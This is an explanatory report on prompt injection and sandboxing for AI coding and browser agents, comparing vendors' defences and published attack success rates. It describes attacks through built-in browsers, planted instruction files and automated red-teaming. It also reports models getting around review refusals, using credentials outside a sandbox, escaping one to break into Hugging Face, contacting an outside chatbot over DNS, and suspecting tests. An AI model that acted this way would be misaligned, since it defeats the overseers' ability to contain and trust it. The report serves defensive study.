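Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview the website it is building or read documentation. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Forever Security reported in October 2026 that web pages could get past the limits of the browsers built into five coding tools. Cursor and GitHub Copilot had received fixes, but Codex and VS Code had none as of October 29. Anthropic, which makes Claude Desktop, had declined Forever's report but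 accepted another company's.

In *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) advises developers to open unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts such pages much more tightly. He also recommends signing in to websites there instead of in the built-in browser. This takes little effort, but the agent then can't see the page or help test it.

### Does trusting a folder count as consent?

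Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, arguing that the user had already agreed to trust the project folder. Forever had received no answer from OpenAI, but Cornelißen reports that the company told *The Register*, a technology news site, that it knew about the problem and was working on a solution.

The vendors have a reasonable case. A developer who trusts a project will usually install it and run its tests. Without a sandbox, the project's code can then read the developer's private files, so a flaw that also lets one of the project's pages read them adds little to the danger. And no vendor can protect people from every project they choose to run.

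Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, replies that nobody can do useful work in these tools without trusting the project, so everyone agrees to trust it. In practice, he says, "that prompt provides zero protection to the user". Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, as Cornelißen points out, so it benefits if people lose faith in the vendors' protections. Weizman's argument still has force, because a vendor can learn little about what people have accepted from a question they must answer "yes" to before they can start work.

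The vendors' case is also weaker for a developer who uses a sandbox. Agreeing to run a project's code within limits doesn't mean agreeing to let a page from that project bypass them through the built-in browser. Few people would guess that trusting a folder could expose files outside it.

The contents of a trusted folder can also change. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex follows an instruction file only in a folder it trusts, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A website can later put a file in that folder without the user's approval. The user's earlier decision to trust the folder then also applies to a stranger's instructions, which weren't there at the time. If those instructions lead Codex to change its own settings, the change affects every later session,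 including those in other projects.

Anthropic's response to another report also counts against relying on the prompt. Noma Labs found a similar flaw in the preview pane of the desktop version of Claude Code. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity and fixed it. Anthropic would have had little reason to treat the flaw as serious if trusting the folder were enough to make it acceptable.

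Microsoft doesn't rely on the prompt alone either. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) announced in July that administrators could restrict which sites the agent and VS Code's built-in browser can reach, and that trust and approval prompts would still apply. This might prevent a malicious page from sending files to an attacker, but GitHub doesn't say whether the restriction covers pages opened from the user's own disk.

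The prompt gives some protection, contrary to Weizman's claim that it gives none. It protects a developer who declines, and since Anthropic fixed the flaws that let project settings run too early, it also stops a project from running commands as soon as somebody opens it. Agreeing to the prompt is meaningful consent to work on a project and run its code within the sandbox's limits, but not to expose the rest of the disk. Vendors should enforce the folder boundary whatever the user answers, and ask again if a project's settings or instruction files have changed.

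### Protecting the files that control the agent

NVIDIA says that an agent should never be able to change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that the user should have to edit them by hand. This covers instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and the files that define hooks and start local connectors. One malicious hook in a shared project could affect everyone who downloads it.

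The rule is inconvenient because developers often want an agent's help with these files, but the agent could still suggest text for them to paste in. Some will paste it without reading it, but an agent following hostile instructions can no longer change the file itself.

For everything else, NVIDIA proposes several levels of permission. Company-wide bans, which no employee can override, protect the most sensitive files. The agent can freely read and write in its workspace, except for the configuration files. A few named exceptions allow specific actions, such as reading the one key a project requires. The system refuses any other action unless the user approves it.

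NVIDIA also says a tool should never remember these approvals. A user might allow one harmless change to their shell startup file, and an attacker could later use the same permission to add a malicious command. Current products are more lenient. Claude Code adds an approved address to its allowlist for later commands, and Codex lets users approve a type of action for a whole session.

Asking every time could worsen approval fatigue. NVIDIA expects the other levels to make such requests rare, which seems plausible for an agent that does the same job every day. A developer who keeps starting unfamiliar projects would probably see many more. For them, remembering a narrow approval until the current task ends might be a sensible compromise.

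### Putting the whole application inside

NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire code editor and everything it starts, including hooks, connectors and the scripts that come with an agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks). If an agent writes a file that makes the editor run a command, the command then runs under the same limits as the agent. A flaw in a built-in browser would expose only what is inside the sandbox.

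Ideally, the sandbox should also have its own kernel, as a VM does, because a coding agent routinely runs code that nobody has checked. NVIDIA says the extra delay from a VM is often modest compared with the time the agent spends waiting for its model. I find that convincing for long tasks, but less so when a developer wants a quick answer and has to wait for a VM to start.

An agent's work can still cause harm after it leaves the sandbox. In its later post, NVIDIA advises keeping everything the agent can write away from places where other software will run it. This is possible for an agent that answers questions in a company chat, but not for a coding agent, whose job is to write programs for people to run. Developers can test those programs in the sandbox and review the changes before using them elsewhere. Review works best if the changes are small enough for somebody to read.

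A long-lived sandbox also collects old code, downloaded packages and saved credentials, which gives an attacker more to steal. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or replacing it on a schedule, such as weekly for a VM. This removes leftovers from the sandbox, but not malicious files that the agent has saved in a connected project folder.

### Supplying secrets only when needed

Programmers often put secrets in environment variables to avoid saving them in a file. This is reasonable if only trusted code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can print the variables. NVIDIA's testers found secrets in environment variables, settings files, command histories and projects' version control folders.

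NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those that the task requires. Preferably, the agent should never receive the credentials themselves. A separate program, called a broker, can obtain a short-lived token and pass it directly to the process that needs it. For example, if an agent has to update a website, the publishing program could receive a token that works only for that site and expires after a few minutes. The agent would see only whether the update succeeded.

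This limits the damage from several of the attacks above. The employee in the phishing exercise would have had no long-lived credentials file to lose, and a chat agent can't reveal a secret it never received. But a hijacked agent could still ask the publishing program to release a malicious version of the website.

OpenAI has its staff store the logins for Codex and its connectors in the operating system's protected password store. This keeps them out of ordinary files, but a developer may have many other credentials on the same machine. Removing those takes longer because older tools often need a permanent key in a particular file.

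### Limiting what the proxy can reach

A proxy or package service between a sandbox and the internet needs its own limits. GitLab recommends allowing it to contact only the package registries it serves. An agent that took control of the service could then reach only those registries. The service should also refuse administrative requests from the sandbox, because a client that only downloads packages has no reason to make them.

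NVIDIA adds that agents should install packages only from repositories the company has checked, not from arbitrary web addresses. Checking can't catch every malicious package, but it is still useful because a review model is likely to approve any installation that looks routine.

Package services are easier to monitor than agents because their normal traffic is repetitive. GitLab describes this traffic as short connections and small downloads, most of which succeed. A connection that stays open for a long time, or a large upload, should therefore trigger an alert. An alert may come too late to prevent a fast leak, so the limits on what the service can contact are still necessary.

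GitLab also advises companies to protect any internal service that a sandbox can reach as if the service were directly on the internet. Many companies are slower to fix flaws in internal services because they assume only employees can use them. If an agent in the sandbox reads a hostile web page or installs a malicious package, an outsider may be able to use those services too.

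## How well do the defences hold in tests?

A prompt injection attack does harm only if it steers the model and the agent can then do what the attacker wants. Most published results measure how often attacks steer the model, but not how much damage a steered agent could do, which depends on the files, accounts and network addresses it can reach. A 1% success rate matters much less for an agent that can read only one folder and has no network access than for one in a browser signed in to the user's bank.

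The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes an incident that would count as a failure in a test of the model but as a success in a test of the sandbox containing it. During internal use, an early version of the model tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had exploited in some training environments. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the same weakness.

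### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get an agent to do what the attacker wanted. Testers build a scenario, such as a mailbox with a hostile email in it, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it carries out the harmful action.

Testers can count successful attacks per attempt or per scenario. Suppose an attacker makes 10 attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds 10 times in total. The rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 10% if each success was in a different scenario, but 1% if they were all in the same one. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a stranger who leaves one hostile review and moves on, and the rate per scenario to someone who keeps trying against the same company.

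Results also depend on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed test uses a prepared list of attacks, so it is easy to repeat with each new model, but a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds and revises the attack.

Anthropic considers reliance on fixed tests a common mistake, but says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who practises on the exact scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how the user has set up the agent, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be detected. Neither kind of test measures a particular user's risk of a successful attack.

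### Why the number of attempts matters

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The reported rate is lower, even though attackers who learn from their failures should do better.

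The gap probably arises because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker may succeed repeatedly in an easy one and fail 100 times in a hard one. Rounding could also explain it, since a rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

The results for Opus 5 show this clustering more clearly. Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, to make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. With the model reasoning before it acted and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker got through about 7.5% of the time, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios well. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have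 succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

Models have become much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it used a graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. The difference between models is too large to dismiss, but the tests may have changed, so these figures don't give an exact rate of improvement.

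Anthropic has since stopped using the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models resist nearly all its attacks. Gray Swan's newer benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. In Anthropic's results, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The test used a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that people had originally devised by trial and error and that had worked well across several models.

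### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic reports these results:

| Models | With the product's review model | Without it |
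|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is better evidence that the Claude models resist attacks than that auto mode stops them. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to only two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are more informative about review, because attacks succeeded about 137 times without Auto-review and 42 times with it. Auto-review appears to have prevented about two-thirds of the successes, well below the share of harmful actions it refused in OpenAI's own tests. Some attacks may have succeeded through actions that Auto-review did not check.

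No successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the attempts were independent, the result would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario mainly show how consistently the model handles that scenario, and they provide little evidence about scenarios the testers didn't write.

If we treat the 72 scenarios as the independent units, the test can't confidently exclude the possibility that up to about 4% of all comparable scenarios would defeat the agent. If the true rate were 4%, a random sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance (0.96⁷²) of including none of those scenarios. Testing three models doesn't lower this limit much, because all three faced the same scenarios.

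Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the models in the test, and nobody had tuned them to defeat auto mode or Auto-review. Both products used the testers' own browser connection, without the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which could perform differently.

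Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger got an agent in auto mode to run an attacker's code by a route the test set didn't cover, Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of outgoing traffic.

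Anthropic's reply is reasonable, but much more modest than an announcement that no attack had succeeded. Crosley argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero success rate as a property of the product. I agree, because the result comes from 72 scenarios, but customers may take it as a promise about every web page and project their agent opens.

### Results for browser agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for browser agents. It tested Claude in Cowork on 129 web environments that it had kept out of training, with ten attempts in each. It selected environments where the agent was certain to see the attack, and a program checked whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting.

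| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

This is stronger evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs test, because the attacks often succeeded without auto mode. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat auto mode's detectors and its classifier independently. But it doesn't make clear whether the attackers could adapt their attacks to auto mode, and an attack designed to look like ordinary work might get past both.

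Cowork always runs the detectors, so users never face the conditions in the middle columns. But under those conditions Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5, which shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to steer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

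In tests from late 2025, soon after Anthropic first previewed its browser extension, an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The 8.0% cannot be compared directly with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, because the two tests used different environments and attackers.

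OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan result in which prompt injection had an 8.5% success rate against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts per scenario. The result combines coding, computer use and other tools, and the card doesn't give a separate rate for browsing.

OpenAI also measures how often agents cause harm in email, web browsers and sales software when their instructions are ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of these tests, compared with 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI then told the models when to ask the user for confirmation, as it does in its products, and the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks stayed at about 4%. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the rates will be higher than in ordinary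 use.

Google has said much less. When VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents in mid-2026, it found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. Without giving figures, Parker says that Google measures how often attacks on Chrome's agent succeed.

### Training a model to find attacks

Writing new attacks by hand is slow, so companies have automated much of the work. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, to train the attacker that found the resignation attack on Atlas. The attacker writes a hostile instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had encountered the instruction and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the instruction, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version.

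OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's private reasoning. The company says its attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had missed. Besides retraining the agent, OpenAI uses the records to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the model.

A later attacker, GPT-Red, also did better than people when both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that OpenAI hadn't used to train GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Tests that rely on human attackers may therefore miss many weaknesses, especially if real attackers can train similar models.

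An automated attacker becomes a less useful test of a model once the company has trained the model to resist it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Red and reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have learned to resist prompt injection in general, or only the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. The Gray Swan test is a better check because the attacks came from outside the company. Astra improved there too, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, which is much less reassuring than GPT-Red's success rate of 0.21% per attempt.

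Google's system builds malicious websites in a closed test environment and tries to divert Chrome's agent. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models generate variations. Google runs the tests whenever its engineers change the agent, so they can see from a rise in the attacks' success rate that they have weakened a defence. It prioritises attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing credentials.

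Outsiders can't repeat most of these companies' internal tests, but anyone can run *CodeIPI* on a new model and compare the results. This open test for coding agents, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has 45 tasks, 35 of which contain a planted instruction. The agent works in a container with fake secrets and no network, so testers can see whether it tries to take the secrets, and no real ones are at risk. The test is small, and developers could train their models on its published tasks.

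### Do agents respect the limits they meet?

Agents may also try to get around a limit when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested what its models did after Auto-review had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. In a similar test, the models instead met a warning from the work environment, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them.

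Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could not be solved without escaping from it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These results weaken the idea that more capable models will inevitably test their limits more. Training can evidently change how often a model tries to escape, though the sandbox still has to hold for the 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave less well in real use.

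### How can anyone judge a sandbox?

Testing a sandbox is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't require a model. A tester can put a fake password in a folder that should be off limits, then run a script that tries to read it and send it to an unapproved address, without having to persuade an agent to try. But the script checks only the routes the tester thought of, so a sandbox can pass the test while a less obvious route is open.

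Anthropic has published the code of its sandbox runtime so that outsiders can inspect it. Researchers can find mistakes in the code that a vendor's description leaves out, but publishing it doesn't mean that a skilled person has checked it. The code also doesn't show how a particular customer has configured the sandbox or which connectors run outside it.

Outside auditors can test the complete product, including those settings, but customers should check what an audit covered. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but approval of a model doesn't cover the sandbox around it.

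Logs can show what an agent did in real use, unless a VM hides that activity from the customer's monitoring software. They must be detailed enough for investigators to use, and they limit the damage only if somebody notices a problem in time. Crosley cites a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS. The monitoring system raised an alert about twelve minutes after the lookup that got a response. A later review found other outside DNS access that the system had rated as less serious than it was.

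#### Scoring seven layers

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a March 2026 proposal for scoring sandboxes so that they can be compared. It scores the strength of each of seven layers from 0 to 4: isolation from the host, use of computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. The examples in the table apply this scale to cases from earlier sections.

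| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A coding agent with the developer's full access |
| 1 | A setting that programs can ignore | OpenAI's first network block on Windows |
| 2 | Software that programs inside can't bypass but an operator can reconfigure | A proxy that all traffic must pass through |
| 3 | The kernel, through a limit that programs can't reverse | Landlock's limits on files |
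| 4 | The resource isn't in the sandbox at all | A password that never enters the VM |

This is more useful than calling a product "sandboxed", because it separates limits that are enforced from instructions the agent is only asked to follow. Each layer also gets a score for how finely an operator can set the limit. The project has scored 26 products and provides a program that tests a sandbox directly. But it inferred nearly all the scores from documentation, so for now they mostly reflect what vendors say about their products.

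The scoring rules can also give false reassurance, because they measure how strong a limit is, not whether it is in the right place. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Cowork's VM and traffic filter would probably have met that standard in January 2026, yet PromptArmor got files out through an approved address.

When customers combine products, the taxonomy uses the highest score for each layer. This makes sense only if the products cover the same programs. A strong network limit around shell commands does not restrict a connector that runs outside it.

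The article is by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in how customers choose sandboxes. He points out that the taxonomy doesn't score how quickly a warning reaches a person or what happens after containment fails, such as whether the system can automatically stop the agent and replace stolen credentials.

He also tried to score the sandbox from which OpenAI models escaped in July 2026 before breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He couldn't score several layers because the public reports didn't describe them. For isolation from the host, OpenAI had said only that the environment was "highly isolated". If vendors published the mechanism and settings for each layer, outsiders could at least check claims like this one.

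He calls the models' escape a red herring because he thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. He may be right about this incident, but Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test shows that the model matters too, because the same sandbox would have leaked far more often with Mythos 5 than with Mythos 5.2.

### Why the products can't be ranked

These percentages aren't a reliable way to rank products, because the same model can get very different results on similar tests. On Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, Anthropic reports a 20.0% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. OpenAI's test used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later competition, so we can't compare Astra's 8.5% on that set with Opus 5's 2.0% on the smaller one.

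One company's models can even rank in the opposite order on a different test. The table compares OpenAI's results for the three GPT-5.6 models, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, with the results in Anthropic's system card.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average success rate | Gray Swan's IPI attacks, success within 15 attempts |
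|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna looks safest in OpenAI's test but least safe in Gray Swan's. The two columns use different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly, but a buyer relying on one column would rank the models in the opposite order from a buyer relying on the other.

The tests also differ in which protections were in use. Anthropic ran the IPI test on Claude without extra safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some. Trajectory Labs left out the companies' own browser protections, whereas Anthropic's browser test included auto mode. Each company chooses which results to publish, and Anthropic paid for the only direct comparison of auto mode and Auto-review cited here.

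Even a fair comparison of attack success rates wouldn't show which product is safest, because it would leave out what an agent can reach once an attacker is steering it. A useful comparison would test each product with the same tasks and accounts, with its normal protections on, and against attackers who can adapt to it. It would also record what the attackers managed to steal or change. None of the published tests described here does all of this.
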